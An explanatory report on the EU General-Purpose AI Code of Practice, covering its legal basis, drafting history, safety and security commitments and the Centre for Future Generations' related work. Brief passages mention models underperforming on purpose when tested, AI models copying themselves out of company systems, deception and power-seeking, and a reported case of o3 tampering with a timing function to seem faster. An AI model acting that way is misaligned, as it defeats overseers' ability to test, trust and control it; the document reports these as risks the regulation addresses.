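# The Centre for Future Generations and the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

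## What are the Code of Practice and the Centre for Future Generations?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary rulebook that AI developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Independent experts drafted it between September 2024 and July 2025. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, worked on advanced AI throughout that time. Little about CFG's part is on the public record. No CFG submission on any draft or statement on the final text is publicly known, but participants could comment on the drafts without their comments being published.

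### Binding duties, voluntary Code

The AI Act regulates, among other things, general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. These models can do many different tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. A company or body that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is a "provider". *Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires every provider to keep technical documentation of the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

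*Article 55* (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) adds heavier duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including by attacking them on purpose to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models and their physical infrastructure against intruders, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that ran the Code's drafting and enforces the GPAI rules.

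These duties have bound providers since 2 August 2025, but they are very general. The requirement to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" gives an engineer little idea which tests to run, or how bad a result has to be before the company holds a model back. EU product law usually fills such gaps with harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. These take years to develop, and none existed for GPAI models when the duties began to apply.

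Lawmakers chose a code because it was quicker. The idea entered the Act late, in the closed final negotiations between the EU institutions. It apparently grew out of a November 2023 paper in which France, Germany and Italy opposed untested binding norms for the most general models and proposed codes of conduct instead. *Article 56* made the AI Office responsible for getting codes of practice written by 2 May 2025. It also allowed the Commission to set common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025.

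The Code is therefore voluntary only in a narrow sense. A provider that declines it still has all the legal duties the Code covers, and must satisfy the European Commission that it meets them by "alternative adequate means". According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider reports the measures it has taken and explains why they suffice, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. A provider becomes a signatory by formally agreeing to follow the Code or one of its chapters, and the Commission then focuses on whether it does so. Signatories can leave at any time and must sign again if the text changes.

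So signing the code brings mostly procedural benefits, namely less paperwork and a more predictable regulator. Signing does not prove compliance. Even full adherence gives a provider weaker legal protection than following a harmonised standard would, because only the standard creates a presumption that the provider conforms to the law.

The final Code has three chapters, as the Commission set out in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all GPAI providers. The safety and security chapter, which includes commitments on model evaluation and incident reporting, among others, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. A company can sign only some of the chapters, but it then loses the Code's benefits for those it leaves out. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter, so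 it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

Under Article 56 as it stood during the drafting, the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, assessed whether the Code was adequate. They published favourable assessments on 1 August 2025. The Commission could then approve the Code by a formal act that gave it "general validity" across the Union. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed that second step. The Commission now makes the adequacy assessment itself, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The amendment left Article 53's reference to an "approved" code unchanged.

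### Which models carry systemic risk

The definition of systemic risk determines whether a provider needs the safety and security chapter. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable GPAI models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread through the many products built on the model.

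Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". Nobody can measure these directly, so lawmakers added a proxy. The law presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication.

The usual estimate of training compute multiplies three numbers:

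training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 comes from counting the arithmetic. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

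6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

That is more than three and a half times the threshold. On the same 15 trillion tokens, a model with 70 billion parameters would come to 6.3 × 10^24 and stay below the line, which a developer crosses at roughly 111 billion parameters. (Some models use only part of their network for each token, and for those the estimate counts only the active parameters.)

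A provider must notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory preamble. The provider may then argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can operate. Compute is a crude measure, and it gets cruder as developers extract more capability from each operation. The Act obliges the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary, but the threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026.

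### How the drafting worked

The European AI Office opened the process on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force. Its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) announced that independent experts would write the Code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The first group covered transparency and copyright. The other three worked only on the most advanced models. The second dealt with identifying and assessing systemic risks, the third with technical measures against them, and the fourth with risk management and governance inside the companies.

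Thirteen experts drafted the Code. They had to distil what participants sent them but did not have to reach a consensus, so they could adopt wording that many participants disliked. They also signed confidentiality declarations that forbid them to disclose details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's written consent, which makes it hard to trace a sentence in the Code to a particular organisation's comment.

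The plenary included all participants and met online. According to the Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), nearly 1,000 people attended the first session on 30 September 2024. Three drafts followed, each with a round of meetings and a period for written comments.

The chairs based the first draft, published on 14 November 2024, on an open consultation and a workshop with providers. The Commission announced in *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) that participants had two weeks to respond. They sent 354 written submissions. The second draft came out on 19 December, about three weeks after that deadline. In *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the Commission asked for comments by 15 January 2025, so much of the work fell during the Christmas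 holidays. The Commission expected the third draft in the week of 17 February, but the chairs delivered it on 11 March. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) gave 30 March as the deadline for comments.

The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, nearly ten weeks after the legal deadline and about three weeks before the duties began to apply. In a closing message to participants, which the picture-industry association CEPIC posted as *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office reported more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 meetings and over 1,600 feedback responses across the three drafts.

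In addition to the plenary, the chairs held workshops for providers only, under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised to share high-level minutes with the plenary, according to the Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024). The arrangement later drew complaints, but it had some basis in law, because Article 56 provides for inviting providers "to participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academia and others "may support the process".

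A think tank could give its views on the Code in several ways. It could answer the open consultation in the late summer of 2024, or apply to join the plenary if it was in the EU's Transparency Register, the public list of organisations that lobby the EU institutions. Plenary participants could join as many working groups as they liked, put questions to the chairs, answer their polls and comment in writing on each draft. In March 2025 the chairs also planned workshops for civil society organisations and for companies that build on GPAI models. Outside the formal process, a think tank could ask a chair for a meeting or brief members of the European Parliament and national officials, since the chairs presented their work to both. CFG is in the Transparency Register today, so it meets that condition for joining a similar process, but its registration alone does not show that it joined this one.

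The form for the 2024 consultation included a warning that contributions "may be made publicly available". The digital-rights association COMMUNIA put a copy of the form online with its own answers. Comments on the drafts went through a form on Futurium, a Commission platform. When the Commission announced each of the three drafts, it explained how to comment but did not undertake to publish the comments. Organisations that wanted an audience for their views published them themselves. The European consumer organisation BEUC published *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025) two days after the comment window closed. *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, by the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes the organisation's participation in the plenaries and all four working groups. An organisation that took part in the same way without publicising it would have left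 almost no public record of its involvement.

### The Centre for Future Generations

The technology entrepreneur Steven Schuurman and the social entrepreneur Laurens de Groot conceived the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in 2021, according to the centre's *Our mission*. It began operating from an office in Rotterdam a year later and set up its headquarters in Brussels in 2023. Older documents use its original name, the International Center for Future Generations (ICFG). Both founders sit on the board, which Schuurman chairs. Thomas Lingard, formerly head of sustainability at Unilever, became chief executive in March 2025, in the middle of the Code's last drafting round.

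CFG's stated mission is to help policymakers "anticipate and govern rapid technological change". It runs four programmes, on advanced AI, biotechnology, neurotechnology and climate interventions. In practice, it studies technologies before they reach the legislative agenda, briefs officials and legislators on them, and then lobbies for particular policies. It describes itself as a "back office" to policymakers. Much of its work happens in private briefings, which is another reason its published papers are an incomplete guide to what it did on any given file.

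CFG is well funded for a think tank only a few years old. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it spent €7,282,136 in 2025 and employed the equivalent of 35 full-time staff. These figures cover all four of its programmes, and the report gives no separate budget for AI. Income that year was €5.58 million, and CFG drew the remaining €1.7 million from reserves. Two philanthropic foundations supplied its seed money. It takes nothing from political parties and refuses "primary" funding from governments and corporations, which leaves room for some funding from both. CFG calls its funding entirely philanthropic in one description of itself, but it also lists public institutions among its supporters, and a British government research agency pays for one of its climate projects. For the Code, the limit on corporate funding matters most, because AI companies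 had the most at stake in the text.

Max Reddel led the Advanced AI team. Its best-known work from the drafting period was a proposal for a "CERN for AI", a large public European research institution for trustworthy AI, modelled on the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The team published a blueprint for it in January 2025, while comments on the second draft of the Code were coming in, and a set of scenarios for the future of advanced AI in June. The annual report's account of the team's work in 2025 covers the CERN proposal, the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking) and a tracker of how the EU enforces its digital laws, but does not mention the Code. An annual report is a selection of highlights for donors and partners, so the omission is better evidence of what CFG was proudest of than of how its staff spent their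 time.

In 2026 CFG's board moved this portfolio into Arq, a new independent foundation headed by Reddel. The Centre for Future Generations' announcement, *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*, is undated, and the day and month of the transfer are not established. The board reasoned that preparing for artificial general intelligence had become a mainstream concern in the EU institutions and needed its own organisation. Arq is financially and operationally separate from CFG, which continues to work on AI under its own name. The Code was finished well before the split, so CFG's record includes what Reddel's team published during the drafting but not what Arq has published since.

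## What do the safety and security commitments require, and how did they change between drafts?

The safety and security chapter turns the AI Act's four duties for providers of models with systemic risk into ten commitments. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set the order of the steps, the deadlines and the evidence that the AI Office receives, but left companies to make most judgements about how much risk is too much. They wrote in a statement on the final text, available on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk rules.

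### One model, from training to market

Aldine, an imaginary company that has signed the chapter, is about to train its first model above the compute threshold. It notifies the Commission on 16 March and plans to launch the model on 1 September. Aldine is too big to use the chapter's simplified rules for smaller firms.

Aldine first has to write a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it will assess systemic risks and keep them at an acceptable level. It has to approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission or at least two weeks before the launch, whichever is earlier, so the deadline is 13 April. It must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. In the Framework, Aldine has to forecast, among other things, when it will have a model that reaches a higher level of risk than any of its existing ones, and disclose whether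 governments or other outsiders influence its release decisions.

While the model trains, Aldine runs quick tests at points it has fixed in advance, such as a certain amount of compute or the moment when more people gain access. Before launch it must complete a full assessment, which starts with a list of risks. Four are compulsory for every signatory:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: the model makes attacks or accidents easier to cause, or more harmful.
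- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- Harmful manipulation: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Aldine also has to search for other risks. It starts from the five types of harm in the Act's definition of systemic risk, which include harm to fundamental rights. For each possible risk, it considers what the model can do, what it tends to do (such as deceive or discriminate) and how people will use it. Aldine then decides for itself whether the risk meets the rest of the definition, including the condition that it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

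Aldine then analyzes each risk on the list. It writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, gathers outside information, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a plain label such as "moderate". The rules for testing are stricter. Testers must draw out the model's full capabilities, with at least as much skill as the people who might misuse it. They must also guard against the model deliberately underperforming because it has detected a test. The chapter suggests giving them at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

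Aldine must also bring in qualified, independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which can be one that has already passed the full assessment or one that was on the market before the chapter came out. The second is for a company that searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but fails to appoint anyone qualified. That company must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

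To make that judgement, Aldine divides each compulsory risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do. For cyber offence, a low tier might be a model that helps a beginner exploit known flaws, and a high tier a model that runs whole attacks unaided. Aldine adds a safety margin in case its tests missed something, then decides whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. If they are not, it cannot go ahead until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment. This decision is central to the chapter. It is also where companies have the most freedom, because they define the tiers, set the margin and judge whether the risks are acceptable, and no test result listed in the chapter rules out a release by itself.

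Aldine can reduce a risk by filtering its training data, training the model to refuse some requests, monitoring what users ask for, or opening access in stages. These safeguards have to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, such as prompts written to get around a refusal.

Aldine must also protect the model's parameters from theft and name the attackers it intends to stop, which must include insiders and outside groups that do not work for a state. The chapter's glossary describes such an outside group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major hacking infrastructure of their own. Insiders include AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. The required measures include encryption, a register of every stored copy and background checks on staff. These security requirements do not apply to a model less capable than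 one whose parameters anyone can download.

By launch day, Aldine has to give the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion. The report also contains the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation so that officials can interpret the results themselves. If the AI Office believes Aldine is acting in good faith, Aldine can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay. As long as the model is among Aldine's most capable, the company generally has to update the report every six months. It must also review the Framework at least once a year.

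After the launch, Aldine must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

Suppose that in November criminals use the model to break into a power company's network. Aldine must report the breach to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved, or within two days if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupts the power supply. The limit is ten days for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for a breach of fundamental-rights law. Aldine must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model played a part. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It keeps the incident records for at least five years, and detailed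 documentation of the model and its tests for at least ten.

### What changed between the drafts

The chapter shrank considerably during drafting. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) set out broad measures and dozens of open questions. Five weeks later, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) had 19 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16, and the final text has ten. The chairs cut the number partly by merging commitments, but they also changed what companies have to do.

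| | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory risks | Six: the four in the final text, plus automated AI research and large-scale discrimination | A list of "selected types"; fundamental-rights risks on an optional list | Four "specified systemic risks", plus a required search for others |
| Outside evaluation | "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" | "independent external systemic risk assessments", unless the model is "sufficiently safe" | Independent "model evaluations", with two exceptions |
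| Risk tiers | At least one tier that is "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards" | At least one "unacceptable systemic risk tier" | At least one tier "that has not been reached by the model" |
| Publication | The framework and model reports, with redactions | Information on systemic risks, "where necessary" | Summaries, "if and insofar as necessary" |
| Whistleblowers | "whistleblowing channels" and "appropriate whistleblowing protections" | A commitment to "not retaliating against any worker" | "not retaliating in any form", as one example of a healthy risk culture |

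The requirements for risk tiers weakened the most. In the second draft, companies had to define tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". In notes to the third draft, the chairs explained that they had removed this requirement because it contradicted companies' freedom to define tiers in different ways. As a result, an outsider cannot assume that one company's third tier means the same as another's. In the final text, a company no longer has to mark any tier in advance as unacceptable. It needs only a tier above its current model and an explanation of how it uses the tiers to reach a decision. One rule became stricter. The first draft let a company use a cost-benefit analysis to justify going ahead, but a signatory can now proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Since the company also defines "acceptable", it is hard to know how much this adds.

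The security commitments changed in a similar way. The third draft set a minimum of "RAND SL3", a security level defined by the American research organisation RAND. The final text does not require a specific level, and companies set their own security goal based on the attackers described above.

The requirement for external evaluation became stricter in the third draft and narrower in the final text. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, thought the third draft had "considerably diluted" the safeguards of the first, but welcomed changes since the second that made it harder for companies to excuse themselves from external assessment. In the final text, external evaluators only have to test the model, whereas the third draft had them assess its systemic risks more broadly.

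The third draft's exception for "similarly safe" models let a company reuse an earlier risk analysis for a new model only if it had derived that model directly from a safe one. The chairs warned that defining similar models too broadly could "open a big loop-hole". The final definition does not require the new model to be derived from the safe reference model. Instead, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and show no other signs of greater risk.

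Under the first draft, companies would have published their documents and justified any redactions. The chairs reversed that default, so companies now publish summaries only if they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the company first judges whether a summary is needed. The AI Office sees far more than the public because companies can redact its copies only where national security law requires it.

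The final wording on whistleblowers is much weaker than the third draft's, though it covers more people because it is no longer limited to workers. A company that punishes a whistleblower may still break the EU's whistleblower directive, which applies to breaches of the AI Act, but it would be harder to show that the company had broken the Code. In their statement on the final text, the chairs pointed to the limits of existing legal protection and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel for anonymous disclosures.

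### The dispute over fundamental rights

The first draft required every signatory to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. In the third, the chairs took discrimination off the list of mandatory risks and put it on a second list with other fundamental-rights risks. A company had to add a risk from this second list to its assessment only if it could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. The change caused open protest in March 2025.

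The chairs' stated reason was that other laws dealt with these risks better. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), quotes them naming the AI Act's own rules for AI systems, the EU's data protection law and its two laws on digital platforms and markets. CDT replied that those laws matter but do not cover the full range of risks from general-purpose models. This objection is worth taking seriously because a biased model can pass its bias on to every product built on it, and rules for individual products catch the problem only after it has spread.

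The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American non-profit, called the change "UNACCEPTABLE" and argued that it contradicted Article 56(4) of the Act, which covers what codes of practice should contain. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also wrote to the Commission that month, objecting to the use of a voluntary code to narrow a law that legislators had already agreed on.

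The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, which makes it odd to treat them as an extra. But the definition covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much weaker models can discriminate against job applicants or leak personal data. The chairs' position is therefore easier to defend for ordinary discrimination than for, say, mass surveillance that only a very capable model could run.

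The final text is a partial concession. Every signatory must now consider risks to fundamental rights when it compiles its list of possible systemic risks, and must draw on examples that include non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and democratic processes. Signatories must always treat harmful manipulation, which can also threaten democratic processes, as a systemic risk. For the other risks in this area, a company can do the required search and conclude that no systemic risk exists.

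### How much was already normal practice

The Ada Lovelace Institute also observed that the third draft drew largely on what companies were already doing or had promised under international agreements. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compare the draft's safety and security measures with the voluntary commitments and practices of leading AI companies. For most measures, they found relevant passages in public documents from at least five companies, including safety frameworks and the reports published with new models.

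Little in the draft was therefore new to the industry as a whole. The method cannot show that any one company already met the requirements, because a passage can be relevant to a measure without satisfying it, and a company may not do what it has publicly promised. The comparison also uses the third draft, and the chairs later replaced much of its wording.

### Reading one commitment closely

Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, shows how much interpretation the final text still needs. Aldine has to assign four responsibilities. Someone, typically a board committee, must oversee risk management. Executives who run research or products must be responsible for the risks they create. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, must support and monitor their work. Someone such as the head of internal audit must assure the board that the system is adequate.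 The chapter describes an arrangement for each role, and a company that adopts all four is presumed to comply. Under these arrangements, the executive who monitors risk cannot also run research or product development.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, examines how companies should interpret the commitment and what they should do first. It concentrates on these four roles, which it finds most in need of clarification. The report interprets the Code without changing its text, starting with the ordinary meaning of the words, then considering the surrounding text and related law, and then the purpose of the rule. It also applies two general principles of EU law, that a burden must be proportionate to its aim and that a rule should have practical effect. It compares the results with good practice in other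 safety-critical industries and turns them into a list of priorities and a detailed checklist.

These methods can give different answers. Suppose that Aldine's head of research also monitors risk. On the ordinary meaning of the words, Aldine loses the presumption but may not have broken the commitment, because the presumption describes only one way of complying. The purpose of the rule counts against Aldine, since a person under pressure to launch a model is poorly placed to judge whether the launch is safe. Proportionality would be a better argument for a start-up with few managers than for a company of Aldine's size. Aldine must also describe the arrangement in its Framework, so the AI Office will know about it before the model reaches the market.

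## What did CFG contribute to the drafting, and what did it want from AI safety rules?

CFG has no publicly known comments on any of the three drafts, under its present or earlier name, and it is unclear whether its staff joined the plenary or a working group. It published a good deal about safe AI between September 2024 and July 2025. In two of those publications it mentioned the Code, in a sentence or two each, but asked the chairs for no changes. Others deal with problems that the Code also addresses, such as who decides which risks are acceptable.

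Most of CFG's public work on AI in these months promoted its "CERN for AI". It published its first report on the idea on 4 September 2024, according to SwissCore's *CERN for AI aims to boost EU competitiveness*. In it, Pataki, Reddel and colleagues urged the incoming European Commission to draw up an action plan quickly. *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* (Reddel and Pataki, 2024) repeated the case for large cross-border investment on 23 October, about three weeks after the Code's first plenary. CFG's annual report for 2025 describes direct contact with policymakers "at political and technical levels" about the proposed laboratory, but the report's AI pages do not mention the Code. CFG may also have discussed the Code with those policymakers, but it has published nothing showing that it did.

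Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the Code's fourth working group, on risk management and governance inside companies. She gave the keynote at a CFG conference in December 2024, the month the second draft came out. It is not known whether she and CFG's staff discussed the Code.

### Who should decide how much risk is too much

The final Code lets each company decide which risks are acceptable. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, CFG researchers Behrens and Özcan had examined how the nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation industries handle that decision, and compared them with AI. They reviewed AI companies' safety policies as they stood on 28 October 2024, just over two weeks before the Code's first draft appeared.

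They found that in all four industries, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk and companies have to prove that their products meet the standard. Inspectors then check compliance more than once. Some limits are numerical. The American nuclear regulator requires operators to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per year of operation, and the chance of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. American aviation rules aim to keep critical system failures below one per billion flight hours.

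Britain's nuclear regulator relies much less on numbers. It judges each plant separately. An operator must show that it has reduced the risks as far as it reasonably can, and that going further would cost far more than the extra safety is worth. So the older industries are not all precedents for fixed numerical thresholds, but they all have a public authority that can reject a company's assessment of its risks.

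Behrens and Özcan found nothing comparable in AI. They checked each company's policy for clear thresholds, a method of assessing risk, a plan for dealing with it, outside oversight and continuous monitoring:

- Anthropic had promised to halt development if a model reached a new danger level before the matching safeguards were ready. It had not yet defined its higher levels, and it named no independent body to check its work.
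- OpenAI had promised independent audits but had not directly committed to publishing its test results.
- Google DeepMind had promised tests without listing them.
- Inflection, a smaller developer, had set no definite thresholds at all.

The companies differed on when to test their models again. OpenAI planned to do so after each doubling of "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better methods), Anthropic after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after a sixfold one. Behrens and Özcan thought the AI Office "might be actively working on" more detailed rules of this kind, and it was, as work on the Code had already begun.

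Özcan turned the research into demands in *AI risk thresholds*, a Centre for Future Generations paper for the governments attending the February 2025 AI summit in Paris. It called on them to agree on international thresholds, starting with provisional ones that combined a limit on training compute with warning signs in what a model can do, including helping to synthesise biological agents, copying itself and improving its own code. Experts would replace the descriptions of these warning signs with measurable limits where they could. Each country would also set up a regulator by the end of 2025 with the power to check that companies complied.

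Nobody can yet measure the risk of an AI model as engineers measure the risk of a reactor failure. Özcan accepted that the science was immature but argued that imperfect thresholds would protect people better than none, and that radiology and food safety had also begun with limits based on expert consensus. This is a reasonable case for provisional rules but a weaker one for worldwide rules, because a badly chosen threshold is harder to correct once many governments have adopted it. Özcan proposed to address this by having the summits revise the thresholds regularly. Companies would also benefit under the paper's proposal, because a model that one country had declared low-risk could enter other markets without repeating the whole procedure.

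Özcan did not mention the Code, but on this question the Code moved away from CFG's position when the chairs dropped the second draft's common scale for risk tiers. The chairs also removed automated AI research from the list of compulsory risks. That risk is close to Özcan's worry about models that improve their own code, although a company could still have to consider a model that does this under loss of control.

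The result looks most like British nuclear regulation, because the company makes its own case for safety and sends it to the authorities. But a signatory can launch a model without approval from the AI Office, while a nuclear operator needs a licence before it can start a reactor.

### A public laboratory under the Code

CFG applied the Code most directly to a public AI laboratory that it proposed creating. *Building CERN for AI*, the blueprint CFG published in late January 2025, put the laboratory's cost at €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The laboratory would train its own general-purpose models. If it placed them on the EU market, it would become a provider under the AI Act, just as a company would.

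Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) wanted the laboratory to adopt a Safety and Security Framework, as the draft Code prescribed. They linked to the first draft, although the second had been out for more than a month. Their framework would tighten the rules as models became more capable. For instance, a model that passed a set level of skill in synthetic biology might need extra monitoring in use and stronger protection against theft.

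They proposed to build on the existing policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and in a footnote called it "telling" that the most advanced frameworks were voluntary and came from industry. The Code's chairs started from much the same material. The proposal and the Code would therefore both have the gaps that Behrens and Özcan had found in those policies, unless new provisions filled them.

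The blueprint's main addition was public control. Under the Code, a company's own management decides whether a model is safe enough to release. In the laboratory, a board of political representatives from the member countries would approve the framework and any major decision to scale up or release a model. A second board, made up of independent experts, would advise the first, help write the framework, help make sure that staff followed it, and audit the results. This is a weakness, because the expert board would be auditing its own work. The final Code handles this better because it assigns risk monitoring and the independent check on the system to different people.

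Several of the other safety proposals also cover ground that the Code regulates:

- **Security.** Sensitive projects would run in secure central facilities with very little outside collaboration. The blueprint's authors wanted to keep technology from rival states as well as from criminals and commercial spies. The final Code does not require protection against state hackers. The blueprint sets no security level of its own, so it is hard to say which would be stricter in practice.
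- **Release.** The laboratory would at first let anyone download its models. It would license more dangerous ones to vetted firms, and run the most dangerous on its own computers so that nobody outside held a copy. The Code lists access in stages as one possible safeguard but leaves the choice to the company.
- **Openness.** The laboratory would protect whistleblowers, publish safety assessments and disclose what its models could do, including models still in training.

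CFG wanted its proposed laboratory to disclose more than companies do under the final Code, where they publish only summaries, and only where necessary. This does not prove that CFG wanted the same rules for private firms, because taxpayers would fund the laboratory, which is a good reason to tell them more.

Petropoulos and colleagues also proposed a "Responsible Governance Plan", which would set out in advance how the institution should change as its models became more powerful. Passing a certain threshold might trigger wider security clearances or an extra vote before a release. They reasoned that managers under pressure make poor decisions about their own oversight, so they should settle the rules while the stakes are still low.

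Most of the blueprint is a different kind of policy from the Code, covering the laboratory's research priorities, membership, salaries, funding and legal form. At least a quarter of the laboratory's resources would go to basic research, such as tools for understanding what happens inside a model. The laboratory was supposed to find better methods for managing risks, while the Code sets out how companies should manage them with existing methods.

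### Loss of control and open models

CFG mentioned the Code a second time in June 2025, in the background material for *Advanced AI: Possible futures*, a set of five interactive scenarios about how AI could change society. The scenarios did not propose rules, but according to CFG's annual report they reached the Commission, which later referred to some of CFG's thinking about AI and jobs in its own foresight report.

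In the background text, the Centre for Future Generations described the Code as a voluntary supplement to the AI Act, meant to guide developers before enforcement began. That description is incomplete, because signatories can still use the Code to show compliance once the AI Office is enforcing the rules. CFG then pointed to an "accountability gap" for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A company that has released a model's parameters cannot monitor users or cut them off, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers, and CFG thought such a company would face less direct liability for misuse. The Code could not have closed that gap, since it explains duties owed to the regulator and does not decide who compensates victims.

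The text also covers two dangers central to the safety and security chapter. People could lose control of AI gradually, by relying on it too much, or because a system deceives them or seeks power. A model might also learn to hide dangerous behaviour during tests, then behave differently once people are using it. CFG cited a finding by the evaluation group METR that OpenAI's o3 had gamed its instructions by tampering with a timing function so that its programs seemed to run faster. CFG offered no remedy for these dangers in the text, but the Code does, at least on paper, through its rules on loss of control and on models that underperform in tests.

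CFG was more critical of voluntary safety policies, under which one company might judge a model unsafe while another released a similar one. Meta had also released its Llama 4 models without the public safety assessment included in its own policy. The Code only partly addresses this complaint, because signatories follow the same steps but can still reach different decisions.

The background text also contains an estimate that bears on which companies need the chapter at all. The Centre for Future Generations reported that the compute used for training was growing four- to fivefold a year, and that better algorithms were making each operation about three times as productive. Multiplying the two gives the combined growth:

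4 × 3 = 12 and 5 × 3 = 15

Effective computing power was therefore growing 12- to 15-fold a year. CFG's efficiency figures suggest that the AI Act's fixed computing threshold could quickly go out of date. If a model needs 10^25 operations today and efficiency triples in a year, a developer could match it a year later with about 3.3 × 10^24, well below the threshold. CFG did not draw this conclusion itself, and it warned that the trends could stop.

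### Enforcement and research

In the spring of 2025, CFG also answered a Commission consultation on Europe's long-term resilience, which had opened on 19 February. Its *Response to the European Commission's call for evidence* asked the EU to enforce its existing digital laws. CFG wanted lawmakers to refine the AI Act and other hard-won laws rather than abandon them during a period of geopolitical tension. It also suggested that the AI Office could become the model for a single EU agency enforcing all digital law, if the Commission designed it ambitiously enough.

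This matters for the Code because much of the final text depends on officials being willing and able to challenge a company's judgement. CFG doubted whether they could. Its January blueprint said that the AI Office struggled to attract well-known leaders and technical experts, whereas Britain's AI Safety Institute had quickly cut through red tape. Without enough specialists, the office could miss a badly designed test even if it received every report the Code requires.

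The response's other main idea on AI was an early-warning system for AI's economic effects. Economists' forecasts of how much AI would raise growth differed by factors of 10 or even 100, so CFG wanted the Commission to watch the relevant indicators closely. The proposal has little to do with the Code, under which companies monitor their own models.

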